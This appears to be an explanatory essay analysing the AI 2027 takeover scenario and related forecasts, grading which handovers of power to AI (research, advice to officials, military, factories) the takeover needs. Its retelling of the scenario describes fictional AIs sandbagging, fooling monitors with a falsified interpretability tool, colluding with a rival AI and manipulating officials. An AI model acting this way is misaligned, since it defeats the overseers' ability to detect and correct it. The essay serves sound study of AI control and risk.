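# How far AI takeover scenarios depend on rushed deployment

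## What the scenarios are and what deployment, adoption and diffusion mean

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story about how AI systems could gain power that humans cannot take back. Forecasters and AI researchers wrote several between 2024 and 2026. The best known is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company builds an AI with goals of its own, and the US government gives that AI one role after another because a Chinese rival is close behind. In 2030, the AI's successor kills almost everyone.

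Much of the story in AI 2027 involves organisations with a reputation for slowness. By the end of 2028, senior officials have come to rely on the AI's advice, generals have taken humans out of the loop, and new factories are producing a million robots a month. If armies, ministries and factories need decades to absorb AI, whether the takeover can still happen depends on which of these steps the AI needs. This is hard to discuss while "deployment" covers everything from running an AI on a company's own servers to a minister using it.

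### One path among many

A scenario of this kind describes a single course of events, specifying the month and sometimes even the vote count in a committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues call theirs a "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". Both can be true, because a path can be likelier than any other single path and still be improbable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. Vivid detail doesn't make a scenario more probable. But showing that one step is unlikely doesn't show that takeover is unlikely, since other paths may also lead to it.

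The detail gives readers something to check. Claims about the future are often too vague to be proved wrong, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted people to be able to see, years later, who had been right. They compare the exercise to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan.

Four people wrote the content of AI 2027: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They worked period by period, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They report that they had no particular ending in mind when they arrived at the "race" ending, in which the AI takes over. They later wrote the more hopeful "slowdown" ending as a branch from roughly the same premises. The story mostly extends existing trends in computing power,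 algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. From 2027 AI speeds up AI research itself, and they thought events from that point could plausibly run five times slower or faster than they wrote them.

The text also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are games where participants act out a crisis. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a four-hour version for 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists. It begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In some of them governments cede power to the leading company, and in some the AI does what people intended.

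Games like this are a reasonable way to find out which moves informed people would consider under pressure. But a player can hand over a role simply by announcing it, so the games are poor evidence of how long a defence ministry takes to rewrite its procurement rules.

### Who can use an AI, and what depends on it

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. The misalignment can be fairly mild. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-3 flatters its overseers and slightly distorts the truth, but mostly does what they tell it. Its successor, Agent-4, is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it deliberately works against the company that runs it. A takeover scenario of this type requires a system with adversarial misalignment.

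Takeover means an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer take it back. This can happen without any dramatic visible event. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, distinguishes several timelines, including the time until an AI has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events, and the time until AIs are openly in charge. The point of no return is the moment after which humans could no longer regain control. In *AI 2027*, it falls around December 2027, about two and a half years before the AIs start killing people.

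Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, for instance to do research or run security. External deployment is use by people outside the company, whether a small group or the general public. In the story, the developer of Agent-5, the most powerful American system, starts using it internally in November 2027. By December, a group of cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders can talk to it. The public gets access in 2028.

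Deployment determines who can use an AI system. Adoption is an organisation's use of AI for real work, measured by how much depends on the AI. If every civil servant in a ministry has a chatbot but uses it only to tidy emails and summarise reports, external deployment there is complete, but adoption is close to nil because no permit, budget or appointment depends on the chatbot's output. Adoption is much deeper in a second ministry where only three people have access, but one of them is a minister who signs whatever spending plan the AI drafts. A survey that counted users would wrongly rank the first ministry higher on adoption.

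Diffusion is the spread of adoption across an economy or a state, meaning how many ministries, firms and regiments come to depend on AI and how quickly. Diffusion can be slow even when a few important offices adopt AI early. A handover is narrower than deployment, adoption or diffusion. It is one decision to give an AI system one role, such as advising ministers, directing weapons or planning factories.

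*AI 2027* contains a small example of the gap between deployment and adoption. In the story, the US Department of Defense expands its contracts with the AI company in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration.

### Two camps

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in AI capabilities and then to a range of dangers for humanity. People who hold this view tend to think that the decisive events could come within a few years and that much of what matters could happen inside an AI company.

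The opposing camp takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world at the pace institutions can absorb it. The essay appeared in the same month as AI 2027. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, lists a critical reply to the essay from July 2025 and an article from November 2025 on what the two positions have in common.

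### How the authors date their own forecast

The title of AI 2027 has misled many readers. When it came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but their medians were later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, falls in 2030.

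At the launch, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story be read as an "80th percentile fast scenario". He and others on the team had later medians than Kokotajlo and thought automation would progress more slowly than in the story, so their views on the speed of adoption were already somewhat closer to those of their critics.

The median forecasts moved later over 2025 and earlier again in 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) records the changes up to January 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also complained that newspapers had exaggerated the shift to later dates by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. The two relevant milestones are AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and full coding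 automation, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Full coding automation | late 2029 | early 2032 |
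| April 2026 | Full coding automation | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The team made the April change because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier. By August they had added two ways of estimating the coding date, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from AI companies' revenue, and these roughly agreed with the old method. Lifland's 80% range for full coding automation was still very wide, running from June 2027 to October 2070 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

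In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the quantities they had forecast were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Scores on a standard test of software repair had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion. They raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July, and the August update gives a range of 70 to 90%.

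A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average rested mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up of AI research by AI, which drives the plot, stood at 17% of the prediction. The authors' side replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue suggests that customers find the systems worth paying for, but it doesn't show whether anyone relies on them to make decisions.

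In November 2026 the research speed-up, the weak point in that grading, became the main reason for bringing the forecasts forward. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, measured by a composite of test scores. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also offered what it called a "guess" that AI itself now accounts for around 80% of the extra speed.

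From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

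Not everyone who takes the METR report seriously goes that far. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR's evidence applies only to automating AI research. Going from that to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, and the report doesn't address how hard that step is. If Tadepalli is right, slow adoption might hold back the technology itself, since much of that data would have to come from hospitals, factories and government offices.

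All these dates are for when AI systems gain certain abilities. Since August the team has stated that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition a system that a company uses internally. A median forecast of 2027 for such a system is compatible with a defence ministry first relying on one in 2029 or 2045.

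The grading includes one early test of how fast institutions move. In the mid-2026 chapter of AI 2027, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership starts to nationalise the country's AI research and sends most new chips to a single site. Lifland and colleagues' August update counts this chapter as "more of a miss", since nothing of the kind seems to have happened, but calls the previous chapter, on the automation of coding, "very on-point". The technical forecast held up better than the one that required a government to act quickly, though one case is weak evidence and China may yet move.

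## How AI systems are given power in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain develops a series of models, Agent-0 to Agent-5, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. Between late 2026 and 2030, executives, officials and generals give OpenBrain's models one role after another, without ever deciding outright to let an AI run the country. Each decision has its own reason, usually one that sounds sensible, and after February 2027 the reason nearly always involves China.

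### A slow contract and a secret model

The first handover to the military is a Pentagon contract in late 2026. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that the Pentagon uses an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids most of the usual rules, and gives the contract a DX rating, which puts the work ahead of other orders. They aren't confident about this mechanism and chose it only to be specific. The contract still moves slowly in the scenario, even though these are some of the Pentagon's quickest tools.

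In the scenario, the contract mainly gives the government leverage over the company. The President adds security requirements to it in February 2027. By May it requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance. Some staff lose their jobs, including people sympathetic to AI safety, whom the authorities see as potential whistleblowers. In October officials amend the contract again to set up the committee that decides Agent-4's future.

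In January 2027, OpenBrain's leaders decide not to release Agent-2 publicly. They say it is dangerous because the safety team has found that it might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. They would also rather use it for AI research, where it triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. About 200 people at OpenBrain, 50 government officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do.

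OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the White House and the Pentagon in February, because only the executive branch could still stop the company. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do so. The model's hacking skill impresses the officials, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President could nationalise OpenBrain, but his advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. Soon afterwards China steals a copy of Agent-2, and pressure to stay ahead in the race starts to shape every decision.

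In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-3 arrives in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirty times. It also keeps this model in-house. The company had promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. In June, managers start to consult Agent-3 on how to divide the company's resources and deal with the government. People are sceptical at first, but become less so as its short-term advice keeps turning out well. It is less helpful on decisions whose results are hard to judge, because it tends to flatter.

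The public release in July has more to do with American competitors than with China. Trailing companies have nearly matched the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January, and they are pressing for regulation to slow OpenBrain down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini, a weaker model that costs a tenth as much to run. Outside evaluators get it only a week before release, and their early results suggest that it would be extremely dangerous if terrorists obtained the model itself. By October, according to a footnote, AI is doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment has risen by about one percentage point in a year. This is much faster adoption than the Pentagon has managed by then.

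In August the President asks whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient. Nobody has connected the newest models yet, although the military has tried older ones for data analysis and surveillance. Officials and the company also agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody uses it in the race ending.

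### The vote on Agent-4

By September Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation, including research. About 300,000 copies run at roughly fifty times human thinking speed, and each is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain also relies on Agent-4 for cybersecurity, because the AI is a superhuman hacker and Chinese infiltration is a serious threat. Some copies watch the network for intruders, some attack it to find weaknesses, and others fix those weaknesses. Agent-4 therefore maintains the security of the data centres it runs in, even though it is the AI that most needs containing.

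OpenBrain uses copies of Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4. They read every line of code and report anything suspicious to humans, but Agent-4 is much cleverer than Agent-3. The company can also check only part of Agent-4's thinking. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, with a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4. That is enough to inspect about a tenth of Agent-4's processing.

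The monitoring still finds warning signs. Agent-4 does better on some safety research tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which is odd unless it has been underperforming on purpose. Probes that look for particular kinds of thought in the model also keep detecting deception and takeover, sometimes when Agent-4 has no reason to be thinking about either. Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. Company leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

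This version of events is optimistic in one respect, because Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such an AI.

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain's growing power, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Concerned researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against it. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive, and that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

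The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining makes the warning signs disappear without changing Agent-4's goals. The vote leaves Agent-4 in charge of designing its own successor, though it gives Agent-4 no new role or users. Agent-4 uses that position to build an Agent-5 that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

### Agent-5 reaches the government

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027, after some debate about whether the company can control it. From the company's emails and messages, Agent-5 soon learns what would alarm or reassure the Oversight Committee. It offers to optimise power plants, develop profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf and help the military win the arms race. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy in all of these areas. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers'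 warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

In AI 2027, senior officials, legislators and generals get access to Agent-5 in December. It is expensive to use, but almost everyone who has it talks to it for hours a day because it is faster and better than any human assistant. Within a few months, Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government.

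December is the point of no return in AI 2027 because the people who could order Agent-5 switched off are coming to depend on it, and from then on they have less and less reason to want to. Agent-5 has no robots or weapons of its own yet. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that humans could probably still switch it off if it attempted a coup, so it holds back.

### How Agent-5 wins trust

Officials trust Agent-5 mostly because it gives good advice. It explains complicated problems more clearly than any human adviser and finds better ways for officials to get what they want. Officials who refuse to use it tend to lose out to rivals who do. This can speed up adoption, because not everyone in a ministry has to be convinced if the people who rise within it already rely on the AI.

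Like a lobbyist, Agent-5 also slants its advice, plays down arguments against its own interests and passes on word of who might be willing to trade a favour. It breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. It deceives the Oversight Committee more elaborately, with a tool that is supposed to read the AI's thoughts. The tool gives accurate answers in every test the humans run, then falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

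Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the AI 2027 story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that superhuman persuasion is probably possible and would speed things up, but that the outcome wouldn't change much without it.

But the remark covers only persuasion. Agent-5 still has to give outstanding advice, fool its monitors and design weapons that work. Typical lobbyists also often fail or take years to succeed, so an AI no more persuasive than they are would need officials who already wanted most of what it asked for. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that officials do. In their scenario, many important people already believe OpenBrain's account of why its AI is safe, and they also worry about the opposition party, voters, jobs and China.

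In AI 2027, opposition to giving AIs power also weakens as time passes without visible harm. People remember that earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes did not come true, so they dismiss the new ones. By 2028 few people take the AI safety community seriously. Some of its members admit that they were wrong, and others soften their views after long conversations with Agent-5.

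The officials' reasoning overlooks that a hostile but patient AI would behave as well as a friendly one while it waited. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-5 is secretly hostile. A month without incident makes it less likely that Agent-5 is hostile and reckless, but it doesn't help distinguish a patient hostile AI from a friendly one. If the minister was worried only about a patient hostile AI, the estimate should still be 20% at the end of the month. Agent-5 is patient. It stands to gain for decades and loses little by waiting, so it values certainty of success far more than speed.

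### From advice to weapons and factories

By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has almost complete control of OpenBrain's computers. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations, and it has completely subverted the monitoring system. It then becomes available to the public. AI 2027 doesn't name the person who approves this, but the approval rests on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, which shows that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. A footnote adds that this is true, but the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals rather than from people misusing it.

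Agent-5 next convinces the generals that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, missiles and missile defences, and perhaps to plan a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons within a few months that could withstand anything China makes. It has also proved to be the country's best strategist in every war game and simulation. Military leaders had been uneasy about letting an AI act without a person approving each decision, but they now set that aside and speed up its use across the armed forces and the arms industry. Chinese AIs are making the same case to the Chinese military.

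By then, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, China's model, have agreed to support each other's interests against humans. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The AIs are therefore partly staging the arms race that each government cites as its reason for trusting its own AI.

To build weapons faster, both governments create special economic zones, where they waive ordinary rules and an AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the very high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and smart glasses, down to the details of building each factory. Most of the new capacity goes into making more capacity. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. AI 2027 bases this figure on the assumption that factories convert about five times as fast as they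 did in the Second World War.

Alexander argues that investors and governments would give an AI the resources it needed. Investors would want a share in a superintelligence, and an AI company could simply buy the factories. In 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the American carmakers except Tesla combined. Governments would help because they were competing with a rival country. If thorough automation made an economy grow by 50% a year and half-hearted automation by 25%, he reasons, a country couldn't risk holding back for much more than a year. He thinks the special economic zones are a natural arrangement when a few data centres are far ahead of everything around them, since the AIs can build on empty land without having to comply with human regulations. He is sceptical that industry could convert as fast as the scenario describes, but he defers to his co-authors' research.

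In 2029 the United States and China agree to end the arms build-up. At the AIs' suggestion, each country replaces its existing system with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. Inspectors check that both sides make the switch, but they can't check the new system's goals, which are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs. After the switch, neither government has a rival AI to turn to. More zones open around the world late that year, and other countries are easily persuaded because the early investors have become so rich.

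People now know that the AIs could overpower them. Most don't worry, since disease and poverty are disappearing and the AIs have done nothing hostile. Early in 2030 the robot economy runs out of room, and the AIs ask to expand it into areas where people live. Governments and the media are too thoroughly captured to refuse. About three months later Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, and uses drones to find the survivors.

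### What slows the AI down

Institutions are still slow in AI 2027. Besides the trouble with procurement, new medicines go through the US drug regulator at record speed in 2028, yet AI 2027 still calls the pace "excruciatingly slow". The public dislikes AI throughout. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, and the gap is wider a month later. After the leak in October, Congress issues subpoenas, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority, and foreign governments hold summits to demand a pause. Protests by OpenBrain's employees persuade the White House not to replace the company's chief executive.

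Little of this slows the people who hand power to the AIs. Drug approval delays medicines, which Agent-5 doesn't need. Public anger leads to job training and unemployment insurance for voters, and helps bring about an Oversight Committee, which then votes to continue. Congress issues subpoenas but doesn't pass a law in time. OpenBrain's leaders, the committee's ten voting members, the President and a few generals make the important decisions, and they can waive the rules that slow everyone else down.

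Alexander draws the same lesson in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. If events move this fast, he writes, there will be no time for safety legislation or a popular campaign, and safety will depend on a company's leaders, its safety researchers and how much its other employees are willing to protest. The military's role is the least certain part of the scenario. A company can quickly change how it uses its own model, but the military would also have to change its training, testing and command procedures. Kokotajlo and colleagues say little about those changes, though they do give the generals reasons to move fast, including a frightening enemy, a convincing adviser and a promise of weapons within months.

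### The same build-up under an AI that humans control

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 have been communicating and brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies. The copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story, and this gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without the researchers noticing. The researchers study its reasoning, find a better training method, and use it to produce Safer-2, which has the goals they intended.

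To keep the lead over China during this work, the government has OpenBrain's American rivals close their most advanced projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. China still catches up by December, which renews the pressure to hurry.

The events that follow are a lot like those in the race ending. In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3 for advice on geopolitics. It gives him three options: do nothing, race for outright victory, or make a deal with China. He chooses victory. Both countries announce special economic zones. OpenBrain begins buying about a tenth of America's car factories to convert to robot production, and the Pentagon gets priority access to the robots. When superintelligence arrives in April, some researchers plead for more time to check it, since AIs have written most of the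 safety case. They don't get more time because DeepCent is too close behind.

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| AI advises the top of government | December 2027 | February 2028 |
| Public release of a superhuman model | mid-2028 | May 2028 |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | projected for mid-2028 |
| Treaty with China | 2029 | July 2028 |
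| Who ends up with decisive power | Consensus-1 | the Oversight Committee |

In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives about four months later in the slowdown ending than in the race ending, but the robots are due earlier. The government, the army and industry adopt AI very quickly in both endings. Humans survive in the slowdown ending because Safer-4, the AI given power there, has the goals its overseers intended.

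In the same ending, China instead gives power to an AI that turns against the government. Chinese leaders distrust DeepCent-2 at first, but it advises the government, works in the military and produces extensive evidence that it is trustworthy. When American diplomats warn them that it is probably misaligned, the leaders suspect a trick. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 it sabotages the government's attempts to put down pro-democracy protests, and the Communist Party falls.

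Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either path. They think the vote to slow down is the better choice, but they call the technical assumptions behind the hopeful ending optimistic, and that ending leaves a small committee with enough power to end democracy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario it would like to happen. As Alexander describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China jointly limit how capable AI may become, and AIs gain final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons only around 2040, once people are very certain the AIs are aligned.

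## Which handovers the AI 2027 takeover needs

By 2029 Agent-5 has a role in OpenBrain, the cabinet, the army, the factories and most people's daily lives, but it may not have needed all of these roles to take over. Slow institutions protect people only if they delay giving the AI a role that the takeover depends on.

### The removal test

The removal test checks whether the takeover still follows when one handover is left out of the story and everything before it stays the same. A handover is necessary if the takeover no longer follows without it, accelerating if the takeover still follows but later or less surely, and incidental if leaving it out makes little difference.

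To test whether the takeover needs a particular handover, we have to remove it from the scenario and let the AI change its plans. Agent-5 is a far better strategist than any human, so if the generals turn it down, it will try something else. If we kept the rest of the story fixed, nearly every handover would seem necessary.

Testing one handover at a time can also mislead. An army under AI direction and factories that make robots could each give Agent-5 the means to use force, so withholding only one might not prevent that, though withholding both might.

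The test covers the loss of human control but not the killing in 2030, a further step for which the AIs need more equipment.

### Use inside OpenBrain

The takeover needs OpenBrain to use its own models for research. AI 2027 supposes that in June 2027, removing all the human researchers would slow the company's research by half. AI is by then making algorithmic progress ten times as fast, so removing the AIs would slow it by nine tenths. By September, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, which adds up to eight or nine years of progress in the two months before Agent-5 appears. Without this speedup, there would be no superintelligence in 2027 to hand power to. Agent-4's research job also allows it to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

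The slowdown ending shows roughly what happens without this step. The committee takes Agent-4 off the work, and no AI takes over in America, even though the government, army and factories still adopt AI very quickly. The comparison is imperfect because OpenBrain also gets outside experts, more computing power and some luck with a new training method.

The takeover needs some leading developer to hand its research to AI, but that developer doesn't have to be OpenBrain. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, and DeepCent is about two months behind. If OpenBrain alone stopped using AI for research, one of them could reach the same point with a misaligned model of its own.

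OpenBrain also puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, which seems to speed up the takeover but isn't necessary for it. Agent-4 gets its plans for Agent-5 past the humans mainly by claiming that the research is too complicated for them and then giving needlessly confusing explanations. It could have done that without controlling cybersecurity, at a somewhat higher risk of being caught.

### What is lost in December 2027

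Agent-5's advice to top officials is harder to grade because it begins at the point of no return. AI 2027 calls December 2027 "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. By then, senior officials have had access to Agent-5 for a few weeks at most. Its public release and wide use in the armed forces come about half a year later, and the robot factories come after that, so Agent-5 spreads widely only after the point of no return.

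Weaker AI has already spread much further than Agent-5. Agent-3-mini has been on sale since July, and in December many more people in government, the media, business and the military start to use software and small AIs that Agent-5 has designed. Agent-5 could have used these to spy or sabotage, but in AI 2027 it never does. It influences events through the few people who talk to it directly.

In the same chapter, however, Agent-5 holds back from a coup because humans could still likely "pull the plug". It seems odd to say that humans are about to lose control if they can still switch it off.

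The two statements are compatible if December is the last month in which humans have a chance. But nothing physical ends that chance soon afterwards, because Agent-5's data centres are still within reach of American soldiers in January 2028. The only thing that changes is how much officials depend on Agent-5. Losing it would feel to them like working without a laptop and being abandoned by their best friend. They are also unlikely to get a warning, because two of the three older models that watch Agent-5 are obsolete and the third, Agent-4, is colluding with it.

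On a less fatalistic reading, December looks like the last chance only because nobody took the later ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues identify it "in retrospect", looking back from a world where governments went on to give Agent-5 weapons and factories. Suppose the generals had refused in mid-2028, and that autumn an engineer had found proof that Agent-5 was lying. The President could have sent people to cut the power. By the autumn of 2029 this would have been hopeless, because the armed forces had swarms of insect-sized drones that could poison soldiers before anyone noticed them, and the factories had been turning out robots by the million.

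The less fatalistic reading fits the details better. After December humans are unlikely to switch Agent-5 off, but they still can until the weapons and robots arrive. The later adoption makes the loss irreversible. December can still be the practical point of no return if Agent-5 makes no serious mistake for most of 2028. That assumption is one of the least certain parts of the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

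The peaceful takeover in AI 2027 requires Agent-5 to advise the elite. If it didn't, and OpenBrain's executives didn't pass along the same advice, Agent-5 would have no quiet way to stop humans from switching it off. It would have to escape or attempt the coup that it considers too risky. Either might work, but the odds would be different and the public would be more likely to notice.

### Weapons, factories and the public

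If the generals had kept humans in the loop, Agent-5 would still have advised the President and worked on defence research and cyberattacks, because OpenBrain gave it more autonomy in those areas in November 2027. The army could have shut it down, but the people who would give that order were asking Agent-5 what to do. Military control by itself therefore speeds up the takeover but isn't necessary for it. Without the AI-run factories as well, Agent-5 would have influence but no force, and would keep its position only while people believed it. Agent-5 probably needs either military control or the factories to gain power that humans can't take back.

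AI-run industry speeds up the takeover, but it is necessary for the extinction that follows. Agent-5 runs on chips that need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and the AIs need robots to provide these without people. If Agent-5 had killed everyone in early 2028, before robots could do this work, the power stations would have failed and Agent-5 would have stopped running soon afterwards.

The takeover does not depend on mass public use of Agent-5, because OpenBrain and the government already follow nearly all its advice by the time ordinary people can use it. The public release brings in money and wins over some critics. If OpenBrain had sold Agent-5 only to the government, more people would have stayed suspicious, but they were already losing the argument.

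| Handover | Date in the race ending | Grade for the takeover | Likely effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | Throughout 2027 | Necessary | No superintelligence in 2027 |
| Advice to a small elite | From December 2027 | Necessary for a peaceful takeover | Agent-5 has to risk a coup or an escape |
| Military control | Mid-2028 | Accelerating | Humans keep an army that could shut Agent-5 down |
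| AI-run industry | During 2028 | Accelerating | AIs can't survive without people |
| Mass public use | Mid-2028 | Incidental | Less money and goodwill for OpenBrain |

All these grades assume an AI as capable as Agent-5. A weaker AI would need more help, and might find roles necessary that are only accelerating for Agent-5.

### Few users who rely on it heavily

The research handover and the advice to officials both involve few people. Adoption is broad when many people or organisations use a system, and deep when their decisions rest heavily on it. In the story, a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend in July 2027. That adoption is very broad, but it doesn't give any AI a say over missiles or budgets.

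AI 2027 doesn't say how many people can talk to Agent-5 in December, but a few hundred would cover the cabinet, the most powerful members of Congress and the senior commanders. So few people would barely affect the figures in a survey of AI use across the federal government, but they include nearly everyone who could order a data centre to shut down.

People can come to rely on AI this heavily without anyone formally giving up authority. In the scenario's 2029, leaders and managers still appear to be in charge, but they sign what the AI recommends.

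Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a similar result on a small scale. In its trial, 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. This kind of work involves choices that have more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. With two equally good options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time.

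The random assignment rules out the explanation that the analysts followed the agent because it had found the better answer. They nominally made the decision, but the agent's preference usually determined it. A general deciding about missiles has more reason to check than an analyst in a study, and more staff to check with. Still, 86% is high for people working in their own field.

### How far AI companies have handed over their research

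Real companies have already made part of the internal handover. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

"Leading" has a fairly modest meaning here. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. In one case, Claude worked out why a software pipeline had broken, fixed it, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time involved.

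Some of the ratings behind the 26% come from Claude itself, which is a weakness. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements like this one, with about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

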